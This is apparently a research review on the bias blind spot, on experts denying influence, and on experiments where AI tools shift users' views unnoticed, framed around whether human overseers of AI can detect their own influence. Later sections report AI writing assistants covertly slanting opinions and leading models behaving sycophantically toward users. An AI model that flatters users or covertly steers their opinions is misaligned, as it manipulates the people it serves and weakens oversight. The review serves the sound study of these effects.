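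Vanity can't fully explain the blind spot, though. *Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) introduced a 14-item questionnaire to measure how large a person's blind spot is. Scores had almost no relation to narcissism or to a general feeling of superiority, and only a weak one to self-esteem. People with larger blind spots were more likely to overrate themselves at easy tasks such as using a computer mouse, but they were also more likely to underrate themselves at juggling and computer programming. Vanity wouldn't lead people to underrate themselves, but they would make both errors if they focused on their own abilities and neglected other people's.

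Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004) argue in *Objectivity in the eye of the beholder* that naive realism, the belief that one sees the world as it is, also plays a part. If I believe my view is what the facts show, I will conclude that something is distorting the view of anyone who disagrees with me. This fits with the introspection account and suggests that overseers will notice bias mainly when they disagree. Two reviewers who have both moved towards the system's view will agree with each other, so neither will have reason to suspect the other.

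Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, suggested that the questionnaires themselves may produce much of the effect. In a typical item, participants read that psychologists have found people to have a certain bias, then rate how strongly the average person shows it. Cooperative participants would repeat what they had just read by giving a high rating, but they have read nothing so definite about themselves. If this is right, ratings of other people should cluster above the middle of the scale, while ratings of oneself should vary more. Mandel and colleagues found both patterns in two experiments with 1,057 people. In the first, 74% rated the average respondent above the midpoint and 50% rated themselves above it.

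This probably explains part of the gap in the surveys. But Pronin and colleagues changed the wording of their second and third surveys from "people" to "some people" to reduce this pressure, and the gap remained. It also doesn't easily explain the results of the social intelligence test, where observers judged one particular student whose score and opinion they could see.

Mandel and colleagues found only weak support for the introspection account. Their participants said they had thought more about how people generally behave than about what was in anyone's mind, even when rating themselves. How much a person relied on introspection explained only about 1% of the variation in blind spots. But the researchers measured this reliance by asking people to report on their own thinking, which, according to the theory, people misjudge. The correlations from the social intelligence test are better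 evidence because they don't depend on such reports.

### Are people with larger blind spots more biased?

Whatever causes the blind spot, an institution would want to know whether the people who claim to be less biased than others really are. They might be right, in which case it is unfair to say they have a blind spot, or they might be the most biased of all, just as some incompetent people can't tell that they are incompetent.

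West, Meserve and Stanovich studied this blind spot in 2012 using classic reasoning problems, including one on anchoring. As Mandel and colleagues recount, people who scored higher on measures of cognitive ability and open-minded thinking had somewhat larger blind spots. The size of people's blind spots was generally unrelated to how they did on the problems, and people who claimed to resist anchoring better than others did not resist it better. So it seems unlikely that the more able people had larger blind spots because they were correctly reporting that they were less biased.

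Mandel and colleagues repeated the test with a proper measure of ability instead of self-reported exam scores. They again found a weak correlation between ability and the blind spot, 0.20 in both experiments. Of the six biases they measured, the blind spot was related to actual performance for only one, the halo effect, which makes attractive people seem better at unrelated things. People with larger blind spots were slightly less prone to this bias, as they had claimed.

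In a sample of 100 people, Scopelliti and colleagues found no clear correlation between blind-spot scores and any of a broad set of tests of decision-making skill. A sample that small could miss a weak correlation. In another sample of 101, people with larger blind spots did slightly worse on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer.

Scopelliti and colleagues also tested whether a short lesson would reduce a common error, explaining people's behaviour by their character and ignoring their situation. The lesson helped people with small blind spots more, and they concluded that a large blind spot may hinder improvement. But their regression suggests that people with large blind spots may have gained less partly because they had fewer errors to correct. Among people who had no lesson, each extra point on the blind spot score went with about 14% fewer errors, while people who had the lesson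 made about the same number whatever their score.

In an experiment closer to an overseer's work, Scopelliti and colleagues asked 178 people to estimate the weights of 30 household objects, then showed them another person's estimate of each and let them revise their own. People with small blind spots moved about 22% of the way towards the other estimate, and people with large ones about 16%. In this narrow sense, those who thought themselves less biased were less influenced by someone else. That was not necessarily a strength, because taking advice usually improves such estimates. The same people also might not discount advice from an AI.

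### What a claim to be less biased is worth

Suppose an overseer says that the system sways her less than it sways her colleagues. How much should this change an institution's opinion of her? Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

odds after the claim = odds before × P(claim | more swayed than colleagues) / P(claim | less swayed)

In Scopelliti and colleagues' samples, about 85% of people rated themselves less biased than the average American. Suppose 85% of overseers likewise say that AI sways them less than it sways their colleagues, and that the more swayed say this as often as the less swayed. The ratio of the two groups' rates is then 0.85/0.85, or 1. If the institution thought an overseer had a 50% chance of being among the more swayed, it should still think so after she makes this claim. The same applies to the 15% who say they are more swayed than their colleagues, since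 0.15/0.15 is also 1.

The claim might carry a little information. If 90% of the less swayed and 80% of the more swayed made it, hearing it would lower the institution's estimate that an overseer was among the more swayed from 50% to 47%. An admission would raise the estimate to 67%, a larger change because admissions are rarer. These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the real ones for overseers, but they show why a claim that nearly everyone makes does little to distinguish one person from another.

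Her claim is not evidence against her, because roughly half of any group is less biased than its typical member, and the people in that half who say so are correct. The gap between how people rate themselves and how they rate others also doesn't show which rating is wrong. People might underestimate their own bias, or they might judge themselves fairly and overestimate everyone else's. Mandel and colleagues found that more able people had larger blind spots in one experiment because they rated themselves as less biased, and in the other because they rated other people as more biased.

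The surveys also asked people to compare themselves with others in general, while an overseer may be denying that AI influenced one verdict. The Stanford students in the first survey rated themselves slightly above the middle of the scale, so they agreed that they had biases. An overseer could likewise admit that AI sways her in general and still be right that it didn't sway a particular verdict. The social intelligence test is more relevant to such a denial than the surveys, because it asked people about a judgement they had just made.

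The blind spot extends beyond students. *Humans’ Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance*, a recent review, reports it across cultures and in investing, medicine and law. Mandel and colleagues cite surveys in which forensic examiners saw much less bias in their own work than in other examiners'.

### Seeing one's own bias in an algorithm

If people judge others by behaviour and themselves by introspection, they might see their own biases more clearly when their behaviour appears to be someone else's. Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024) tested this in *People see more of their biases in algorithms*. Participants made decisions that could be swayed by something irrelevant, such as a person's race, and then judged how biased the decisions were. They saw more bias in the decisions of an algorithm trained on their choices than in the choices themselves.

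The algorithm might have exaggerated people's biases, so in some versions the researchers showed people their own ratings and said an algorithm had produced them. People still saw more bias in these ratings than in those presented as their own. Morewedge explains in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* that the effect also persisted when people could earn a cash bonus for matching another participant's judgment of the bias in the same decisions. People saw about as much bias in the algorithms as in other people's decisions, which suggests that they weren't just suspicious of machines.

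Participants were more likely to say that race had influenced the algorithm than that it had influenced them. They showed no such difference for a legitimate consideration such as user reviews, so they had not become more critical of everything. The effect was strongest in people with the largest blind spots, and participants were more willing to correct biased decisions if they thought an algorithm had made them.

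An institution could borrow this method by showing an overseer her own past verdicts as if they were someone else's. It would also have to show her what the system recommended in each case, because she couldn't tell from the verdicts alone whether the person who gave them was following the system. She might find a long run of agreement suspicious in an anonymous colleague but excuse it in herself because she remembers how carefully she read each case.

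Nobody has yet tried this method for AI influence, which would be harder to spot than racial bias because an overseer who agrees with a good system most of the time may be doing her job well, whereas race shouldn't affect a rating at all. The method also depends on her not recognising her own cases, and an institution that deceives its reviewers may lose their trust. In *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own*, Morewedge told Advanced Science News that the work is at an early stage and suggested using it in training to give people a more realistic idea of how biased they are.

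## Do experts know when they have been influenced, or do they deny it?

Unlike the shoppers who chose stockings and the students who rated their own biases, an overseer is usually skilled at her task, and she might reasonably expect years of practice to have taught her what influences her verdicts. If they haven't, she may show expert denial, which means she says that something did not affect her judgement when measurement shows that it did. Researchers have looked for expert denial among estate agents, doctors, forensic examiners and government risk analysts, and the evidence is much better for some of these professions than for others.

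### Estate agents and the listing price

The best-known case is an experiment that Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale published in 1987, which Plous (1993) describes in the textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment*. Dozens of estate agents each spent twenty minutes looking round one of two houses for sale in Tucson, Arizona. They had a ten-page packet with everything an agent would normally use to value a house, including details of nearby sales, but not the official appraisal. The packets for each house differed only in the listing price, which was 11 or 12% below the appraised value, 4% below, 4% above, or 11 or 12% above.

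The agents then gave their own estimates. These are some of the averages for the more expensive house, which the official appraisal put at $135,000:

| Listing price in the packet | Agents' appraisal | Reasonable price to pay | Lowest offer to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $119,900 | $114,204 | $111,454 | $111,136 |
| $129,900 | $126,772 | $123,209 | $122,254 |
| $139,900 | $125,041 | $124,653 | $121,884 |
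| $149,900 | $128,754 | $127,318 | $123,818 |

Researchers often summarise a shift like this with an anchoring index:

anchoring index = (average estimate after the high price − average estimate after the low price) / (high price − low price)

Agents who ignored the listing price would have an index of 0, and agents who followed it dollar for dollar would have an index of 1. For the appraisals in the table, the index is 14,550/30,000, or 0.485. McMullen's *Thinking, Fast and Slow in Real Estate Sales* summarises the version of the experiment that Daniel Kahneman made famous, in which the index was 41% for agents and 48% for business students with no experience of selling houses. The agents resisted the listing price only slightly better than the students.

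Dozens of agents were split across two houses and four listing prices, so each average rests on perhaps a dozen people or fewer. The averages also don't rise steadily with the listing price, since agents who saw $139,900 appraised the house at less than those who saw $129,900. Nearly all of the shift comes from the lowest price. Between $129,900 and $149,900, the index for appraisals is only about 10%. This pattern may be noise, or the agents may have taken an unusually low price as a sign that something was wrong with the house, since overpricing is common but sellers seldom ask too little without a reason.

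Accounts differ on whether the agents denied that the listing price had influenced them. In Plous's account, the researchers asked the agents for the top three considerations behind their estimates, and only about one in ten mentioned the listing price. McMullen writes that the agents claimed to have ignored it and took pride in this, while the students conceded that it had influenced them. A column on interest.co.nz retells what seems to be the same experiment without naming it, and reports that 81% of the agents said the listing price had no effect on them. The retellings blur the difference between leaving the listing price out of the top three considerations and saying that it had no effect.

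Still, the few agents who mentioned the listing price can't account for the whole shift. If a tenth of the agents mentioned it, they would have added only 10 percentage points to the 41% index, even if they had followed the price dollar for dollar. The other 31 points must have come from the remaining nine-tenths, whose own index would then be about 34%. So most of the influence fell on agents who didn't mention the price, though we can't tell from the averages which of them were influenced.

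The agents may have felt so independent because they thought the listing price was too high whichever one they saw. Those who saw $149,900 recommended selling at about $131,000 on average, and those who saw $119,900 recommended just under $118,000. An agent in the first group could sincerely remember lowering an inflated price, but she had no way of knowing what she would have recommended after seeing the lower one. Likewise, an overseer who raises a model's proposed risk score from 3 to 4 will remember disagreeing with the model. She did disagree, but the model still influenced her if she would have given the case a 6 on her own.

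Da Silva, Matsushita and colleagues (2019) revisited the experiment in *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* and found stronger anchoring in both groups, with an index of 67% for agents and 86% for undergraduates. They suggest that the agents anchored unconsciously while feeling overconfident, whereas the students had no idea what the house was worth and used the listing price on purpose. This would explain why students might be more willing to admit being influenced, because people can report a strategy they chose. But the index measures only how far estimates moved, not whether anyone moved them deliberately.

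### Doctors and drug companies

Drug companies give doctors meals, gifts and trips. Many doctors say that none of this affects what they prescribe, and they have been accused of denial for decades. *Of Principles and Pens* (Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee, 2001) surveyed trainee doctors in internal medicine at one university. Of these, 61% said that promotions and contacts with the industry did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% believed the same of other doctors.

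This is the bias blind spot again, though some of the trainees who said they were not influenced may have been right. Researchers need records of what doctors prescribed to show that anyone is wrong.

*The Effects of Pharmaceutical Firm Enticements on Physician Prescribing Patterns* (1992), by James Orlowski and Leon Wateska, compares doctors' expectations about their own prescribing with their hospital's pharmacy records. Drug companies had invited the doctors on all-expenses-paid trips to resorts for symposia on two drugs. The researchers interviewed ten of the doctors invited to each symposium, and most believed that the trip would not change their prescribing. The pharmacy records covered 22 months before each symposium and 17 months after it. Average use of one drug rose from 81 units to 272, and of the other from 34 to 87. Use at large hospitals across the country did not change in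 the same way.

These increases are large, but they are weaker evidence of denial than the estate agents' averages. The pharmacy's figures cover the whole hospital, so they don't show who prescribed the extra drugs. A few enthusiastic doctors might have caused most of the rise while the doctors who denied any influence prescribed as before. A few agents would have less effect on their average, because an agent's valuation can hardly move by more than a dollar for each dollar the listing price moves, whereas there is no such limit on how often a doctor can prescribe a drug. The companies may also have chosen a hospital where interest in the drugs was already growing, and doctors may have learned something useful at the symposia.

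Newer research deals better with cause and effect. In *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* (2021), Carey, Lieber and Miller linked a federal database of payments to doctors between 2013 and 2015 with prescriptions under Medicare Part D, the US public drug insurance scheme mainly for older people. They compared each doctor's prescribing of a given drug before and after a payment from its maker. Prescribing rose in the months just after the payment. Paid and unpaid doctors had shown no difference in trend before it, which makes it unlikely that companies were just paying doctors who were about to prescribe more anyway.

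Carey and colleagues also checked whether patients were worse off. After a payment, doctors prescribed slightly less effective drugs on average, but the difference was probably too small to matter clinically. When five major drugs lost their patents, doctors who had received payments switched their patients to cheap generics as quickly as doctors who hadn't. A doctor who says that industry money doesn't harm her patients may therefore be closer to the truth than one who says that it doesn't influence her.

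Together, the surveys and prescribing records show that many doctors believe they are immune to an influence that affects doctors on average. An institution that relied on such assurances from its staff would be taking a risk. However, the surveys and records cover different people, so they can't show that any particular doctor's denial is false.

### Forensic examiners

Forensic examiners compare fingerprints, bullets and other evidence, and courts rely on their independence much as AI developers rely on the independence of overseers. Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues surveyed 403 experienced examiners from 21 countries for *Cognitive Bias and Blindness* (2017). About 71% agreed that cognitive bias is a cause for concern in forensic science as a whole, but only 52% said the same of their own specialty and 26% of their own judgements. Many also believed that examiners can reduce bias by sheer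 willpower.

Experiments with working examiners suggest that more than a quarter of them should worry about being influenced. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) reviews this research and describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners unknowingly judged prints they had judged before. This time, the researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi, and the examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements.

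This design comes closer than most to measuring influence on an individual, because each examiner's earlier verdict stands in for Y(0), the verdict she would have given without the story about the suspect. But Itiel Dror and David Charlton's 2006 experiment included only six examiners, and the 17% is four changes among 24 judgements. Examiners also change their verdicts when nobody has told them anything about the suspect. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 72 examiners some of the same prints about seven months apart. The examiners failed to repeat roughly one in ten of their identifications and exclusions, mostly because they switched to "inconclusive". At that rate, four changes out of 24 could easily be mostly chance.

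Stewart and Kukucka cite similar results from toxicology, bloodstain analysis and digital forensics, and a study in which DNA analysts read the same mixture differently if they knew one suspect had accepted a plea bargain. In another experiment, researchers shuffled the list of possible matches from a fingerprint database before examiners saw it. The examiners spent longer on the print at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was. Irrelevant information generally has more effect when the evidence is ambiguous, so an examiner may be wrong that it couldn't sway her on a smudged print, even if she is right about an easy one.

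The cleanest evidence comes from *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), in which Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard measures of risk. They led some experts, chosen at random, to believe they were working for the prosecution and the rest to believe they were working for the defence. The two groups should therefore have given similar scores, but those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to score the offenders as riskier. The gap reached 0.85 standard deviations in one comparison and was generally larger on the measure that left more room for judgement.

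The side that hires an expert has no bearing on how dangerous an offender is, so this influence is not a sensible response to information. Yet forensic evaluators view their own bias much as other examiners view theirs. Zapf, Kukucka and colleagues (2018) surveyed 1,099 of them for *Cognitive Bias in Forensic Mental Health Assessment* and found that more saw bias in their peers' judgements than in their own. More experienced evaluators were less likely to regard bias as a concern in their own work. They might have learned to avoid it, but the survey did not measure how biased anyone was.

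### Risk analysts: less biased, but no better at seeing it

The strongest contrary evidence comes from people whose job resembles an AI overseer's. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested specialists who estimate the likelihood and impact of wars, floods, pandemics and other threats for a European government. The study recruited 71 national risk analysts, more than half of all those in the country, at a conference in 2022 and compared them with 118 master's students in risk-related programmes. After exclusions, it had complete answers from 56 analysts and 116 students.

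The researchers measured confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Participants chose how to test a rule or find the cause of an outcome, and scored a point each time they picked a test that could only support their hypothesis. Only some of the problems concerned national risks. Participants also filled in a questionnaire on the bias blind spot.

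The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students, both on problems about risk and on the other problems. Heerma van Voss and colleagues had expected them to do better only on the risk problems, because earlier research suggested that the benefits of expertise seldom extend beyond the expert's field. Age, education, command of English and previous knowledge of cognitive biases did not explain the difference. Experts may well be harder to mislead than most research on anchoring suggests, and it would be wrong to assume that every overseer is as suggestible as a student.

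The analysts still showed considerable confirmation bias, with average scores of at least 0.35 on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (bias on every problem). The comparison also can't show that experience caused their advantage. They were about twenty years older than the students on average, and a government had picked them for the work, so they may already have been good reasoners before they became analysts.

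Both groups rated themselves less biased than the average person, on risk as well as on other subjects, and this blind spot was about the same size in each. The researchers had predicted a larger one among analysts, who have more to lose by admitting to bias because their professional standing depends on being accurate. Within each group, the size of a person's blind spot had no detectable relation to how much confirmation bias they showed.

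The analysts showed less bias than the students but were apparently no better at judging how biased they were. They might have been right to believe they were less biased than most people, but the students believed the same of themselves just as firmly.

The evidence that there was no correlation is somewhat weaker than the evidence for the difference between the groups. With only 56 analysts, the study could easily have missed a modest correlation. Some of the tests were also imprecise. When the researchers tried out their new risk problems online, one set had a reliability of 0.67 and the other 0.52, where 1 would mean that the items measured the same thing perfectly. Such imprecision pushes any measured correlation towards zero. Confirmation bias is also a habit of reasoning, which is not quite the same as being influenced by someone else's analysis. An overseer with little confirmation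 bias might question a model's conclusions more carefully, but the study did not test this.

Between the two rounds of tests, everyone had about 40 minutes of training. A 15-minute lecture explained how biases distort decisions. The participants then worked in a group on Carter Racing, a business case based on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, in which people tend to overlook the evidence that would prove them wrong. After the training, confirmation bias fell by similar amounts in analysts and students. The blind spot also shrank a little, but the people whose blind spots shrank the most were not the ones whose reasoning improved the most.

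The improvement is encouraging, because the session was cheap and the analysts didn't resist it. But Heerma van Voss and colleagues gave the second test on the same day and had no group that took both tests without the training, so practice could explain some of the improvement. A difference in difficulty can't explain it, because half of the participants got one set of problems first and half got the other. If the training did work, it made people reason better without making them noticeably better judges of their own bias.

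### Three reasons an expert might deny it

Plous thinks that many of the estate agents were simply unaware of the listing price's effect, but allows that some may have been reluctant to admit relying on a price that somebody else supplied. A third possibility is that an agent knows the listing price affected her and doesn't mention it because she considers it ordinary information about the house. The story is usually taken to show that experts can't see what influences them, which is only the first of these explanations.

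An expert could miss an influence because it changes which facts come to mind. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, argue that an anchor works by bringing to mind whatever fits it. An agent who has seen a high listing price notices the new kitchen, while one who has seen a low price notices the cracked driveway. If asked for her reasons, the first agent will truthfully mention the kitchen. In their experiments, the anchor affected people less when they had to think about how an item differed from it. Asking them to think about the similarities made no difference, presumably because they were already doing so. The participants weren't experts, but the mechanism doesn't depend on ignorance. An expert knows more about houses and so has more features to choose from, and Chapman and Johnson found that anchoring got stronger when people had first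 listed features of the item.

Experts, especially doctors, may also stay silent out of self-interest. A doctor who says that a free trip changed her prescribing admits to something close to misconduct, and a forensic examiner who admits to bias may have to repeat it in court. But the results for the risk analysts count against self-interest as a general explanation. The analysts had professional reputations to protect and the students had almost none, yet the two groups made similar claims about themselves. The blind spot also persisted even though the study guaranteed anonymity, which should have removed some of the reason to lie.

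Experts may regard the influence as legitimate, and this possibility deserves more attention. An agent can learn something from a real listing price about what the seller and the seller's own agent think the house is worth, and a doctor can learn something about a drug at a symposium. Chapman and Johnson say that the listing price should be irrelevant to an appraisal, but an agent might disagree. If she thinks of the listing price as part of the market, she isn't denying its influence when she says she relied on her knowledge of the market.

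This can't be the whole explanation, because irrelevant numbers have a similar effect. Chapman and Johnson describe a demonstration in which people used the last digits of their telephone numbers to produce a date, then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. People who produced later dates tended to make later guesses. Chapman and Johnson also found anchoring in their own experiments with completely random anchors.

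Anchoring affects experts too. For *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had German legal professionals roll a pair of loaded dice to determine the prosecutor's demand in a shoplifting case. Those who rolled the higher total gave an average sentence of about 7.8 months, and those who rolled the lower one gave about 5.3. They had thrown the dice themselves, so they could hardly have believed that the number was relevant to the crime. In a further experiment, arguments for guilt came to mind more readily after a high demand than after a low one, as the theory of anchoring would predict.

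The explanations make different predictions, so researchers could separate them:

| Why the expert denies influence | If she reports in private and earns a bonus for accuracy | If she knows that the number is random | If the question is "What would you have said without it?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can't see it | Her report stays inaccurate | It still influences her | Her answer stays too close to the verdict she gave |
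| She sees it but won't say so | Her report becomes accurate | She resists it if she can | She still conceals the difference, unless she has a reason to be honest |
| She counts it as legitimate information | Her report becomes accurate if the question is clear | The influence disappears | She describes the difference accurately |

To test whether experts are denying an influence they know about, a bonus must reward them for reporting it correctly. Paying people for accurate estimates instead tests whether they can correct for the influence. Plous notes that such payments have not eliminated anchoring, which suggests that people can't simply switch it off, though they might still be aware of it.

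The best test would also need many judgements from each expert. Suppose an overseer scores the risk in 40 cases, and before scoring each one she sees a score that the researchers have randomly set high or low. The difference between her average scores in the two conditions is a rough measure of how much the displayed scores anchored her. The researchers could then ask her, privately and for a bonus, how much those scores influenced her, and ask an outsider to guess the same thing from a description of the task. If overseers who were anchored more on this measure also report more influence, and their reports are more accurate than the outsiders' guesses, they have some awareness of how they were influenced. None of the experiments on agents, doctors or forensic examiners did all of this.

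For now, the most reasonable guess is that experts both fail to see the influence and are reluctant to admit it, in proportions that differ between professions. Failure to see it probably matters most when the influence comes from a number or the order of a list, while reluctance should matter more when money is involved. An institution needs to know which problem it has, because anonymity might help a reluctant overseer be honest but wouldn't help one who can't see the influence.

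Legitimate information may be the hardest of the three to deal with in AI oversight. Forensic science has already faced this problem. A confession makes it more likely that a suspect left the fingerprint, so an examiner who takes it into account isn't reasoning badly. But official guidance cited by Stewart and Kukucka tells examiners to "draw conclusions solely from the physical evidence", and some laboratories now keep such details from them. The jury will hear about the confession anyway. If the confession has also influenced the examiner's conclusion, jurors will count it twice, because they will think the confession and the fingerprint are independent evidence.

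A risk rating from an AI system with a good record is much like the confession. A low rating is evidence that the risk is low, so a sensible overseer may give it some weight and see no reason to call this influence. If her organisation then treats her agreement as an independent check on the system, it counts the system's rating twice, even though she has reasoned well and answered honestly.

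## Do ordinary users notice when an AI has changed their minds?

The estate agents and forensic psychologists were not working with AI, but since 2023 several teams have run similar experiments on ordinary people who were. Most participants were adults who take part in online studies for a few dollars. To be useful here, an experiment has to measure both how much the AI changed people's views and what those people believed had happened to them. Researchers measure the first fairly well. For the second, they have asked quite different questions, and a person can answer one correctly and another incorrectly. Some studies asked whether the AI was balanced, some whether it had any influence, and some only whether it was helpful.

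### Writing with a slanted assistant

The best-known experiments, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), had 2,582 participants in all. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. Some wrote alone. Others used an autocomplete tool that the researchers had set to suggest phrases favouring testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without the tool. Afterwards everyone rated their opinion of standardized testing on a five-point scale, along with their opinions on unrelated topics that disguised the purpose of the study.

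People who had used the tool ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who had written alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole shift. But people may also skim a list more easily than a phrase that appears mid-sentence as they write. Around 30% of the tool's users accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. That should worry anyone who judges her independence by the suggestions she turned down, as the neuroscientist with the grant proposals seems to. However, these users chose whether to accept suggestions, so this result is less secure than the comparison between randomly assigned groups.

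About three-quarters of the people who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also disagreed that the tool had influenced their thinking or arguments.

The users were wrong about the tool's balance, because the researchers had built in a slant. It is harder to say whether they were wrong about the tool's influence on them. An average shift of half a point could mean that half of the users moved by one point, or that a quarter moved by two points and the rest didn't move. In the second case, three quarters of the users could truthfully say that it had not influenced them.

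The second experiment partly settles this. In it, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who used the slanted tool moved from their earlier opinions towards the AI's, and the control group did not. But this group result can't show that any particular person's denial was false.

The researchers also told some participants about the slant before they wrote and others straight afterwards, but neither approach made the shift smaller. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this surprised the team, since similar warnings have worked against misinformation. Science News compares the warning to the notices under chatbots about possible mistakes, which many users have probably stopped reading, so a blunter warning might have had more effect. But even from a blunt warning, people would learn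 only about the tool, not whether their own opinions had changed.

Nobody knows exactly why co-writing changes opinions. Williams-Ceci suggests three possible reasons: people may consciously adjust their stated opinion to fit what they have written, they may infer their opinion from what they have written, or the AI's points may come to mind more easily afterwards. People could report a conscious adjustment, but in the other two cases they would have little to notice, because the essay and the thoughts that come to mind are their own. The widespread denials of influence fit these two explanations better, though people who knowingly changed their opinion to match their essay might not attribute the change to the AI.

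An earlier experiment by Maurice Jakesch, one of the same researchers, found much the same pattern. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people whether social media is good for society. Those with a slanted assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and significantly more likely to say they held that opinion.

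### Bias that is there before the advice

Mor Naaman, another member of the team, told Science News that he now turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the idea began with him. This sensible precaution resembles asking an overseer for an unaided verdict before she opens the system's analysis. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, give a reason to think this precaution may not be enough for someone who works with the same system every day.

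In one experiment, 120 people watched clouds of moving dots for one second at a time and estimated what percentage of the dots was moving to the right. They did 30 trials alone, then 30 with each of three simple algorithms. One algorithm was always correct, one was noisy, with errors in both directions, and one was biased, overestimating the percentage by about 25 points on average. Participants always gave their own estimate before the algorithm's answer appeared, so they could not have copied it.

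Glickman and Sharot defined a person's bias as the average of her estimate minus the true percentage. The influence of an algorithm is then the change in that average:

AI-induced bias = bias while working with the algorithm − bias when working alone

With the biased algorithm, people's average bias rose from 0.62 to 2.66 points. With the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. When another 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm, for longer, their bias averaged about 5 points and grew over time.

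The effect was larger in a task with less exact answers. People glanced at 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but the AI called about 65% of all the sets sad. When people worked alone, they called 49.9% sad on average. While working with the AI, they called 56.3% sad, and by the last block of trials 61.4%. They again made these judgements before seeing the AI's answer. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such drift. Those answers were less biased than the AI's, and participants trusted them less.

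So an overseer's verdict can already contain the system's influence, even if she writes it down before consulting the system. Participants may have been reasonable to learn from the AI, since they had no answer key, and someone who thinks an algorithm judges dots better than she does has good reason to adjust towards it.

After the dots task, participants rated how much each algorithm had influenced them. They said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, and the biased one about as much as the noisy one. But Glickman and Sharot measured equal influence from the accurate and biased algorithms.

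"Equally" needs care because the accurate algorithm reduced people's errors, while the biased one shifted their estimates to the right. Glickman and Sharot had to put both effects on a common scale before comparing them. Participants may also have taken "how much did it influence you?" to mean "how much did you rely on it?", since they had been deciding on each trial how much weight to give the algorithm in a joint answer. If so, they were reporting how much they trusted it. An institution that asks its overseers about influence might get the same kind of answer, and would then hear least about the systems they distrust but have still picked up habits from.

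### Ranking the sources

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 participants consider buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants read each product's description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of four actual reviews, one at a time and in either order. The researchers reversed the wording of some summaries, so that an easy menu became a clunky one, and also varied whether the reviews were good or bad. After each stage, participants rated the product and their likelihood of buying it from 1 to 5. The researchers measured each source's influence as the change in rating just after it appeared.

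The AI summaries moved people's ratings toward the summary by about 0.6 points on average. The effect was larger when the summary came before the reviews than when it came after. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people sided more with the reviews, and one participant explained, "I listen to people over AI."

To measure awareness, the researchers had participants rank the three sources by how helpful they had been. People ranked the AI summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it was the stronger influence in 27 or 28% of them. The ranking matched the measured influence in about two-thirds of cases. In about 28% of cases, people ranked the reviews higher although the summary had influenced them more, and the reverse happened in only about 5%.

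These figures are not quite consistent. If people ranked the summary higher in 15.6% of cases and were mistaken in 5%, they were right in about 11%. Adding the 28% in which they overlooked the summary's effect means it was the stronger source in 39% of cases, not 27 or 28%. Perhaps the analysis treated ties unusually, since people often didn't change their rating at all. With either figure, the summaries were the stronger source much more often than people recognized in their rankings.

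One larger difficulty is that helpfulness isn't the same as influence. A person can find a summary unhelpful, because it is vague or she can't check it, and still know that it put her off the camera. Another is that the measure of influence is weighted heavily toward whatever came first. Suppose a shopper rates the camera at 3, reads a glowing summary and moves to 5, then reads glowing reviews and stays at 5. All of the measured influence goes to the summary. But if the reviews alone would have taken her to 5, the summary made no difference to her final rating, so its influence in the sense of Y(1) − Y(0) is zero. She might then be right to say that the reviews mattered more.

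Wang and colleagues also had not planned this analysis, and they call it exploratory. They did find some evidence of awareness. People tended to give a better rank to a source that had moved them more, although the correlations were modest, between 0.22 and 0.25. The experiment suggests that people underrate AI summaries, but it is too indirect to show by how much.

### Flattery and confidence

An AI can also influence someone by agreeing with her. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the effects of sycophancy in three experiments with 2,405 participants. An earlier version under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments in detail,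 both on everyday moral advice about who is in the wrong in a quarrel.

In one experiment, 804 people read about a conflict in which most outside observers blamed the narrator. They then read a response from either a sycophantic AI that sided with the narrator or a more candid one that agreed with the observers, and answered questions as if they were the narrator. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of the two kinds of AI over eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, people with the sycophantic AI rated themselves more in the right than people with the candid AI did, by about 2 points in the first experiment and about 1 point in the second. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends. Both experiments compared one AI with another, so part of the difference may be due to the candid AI persuading people that they had behaved badly.

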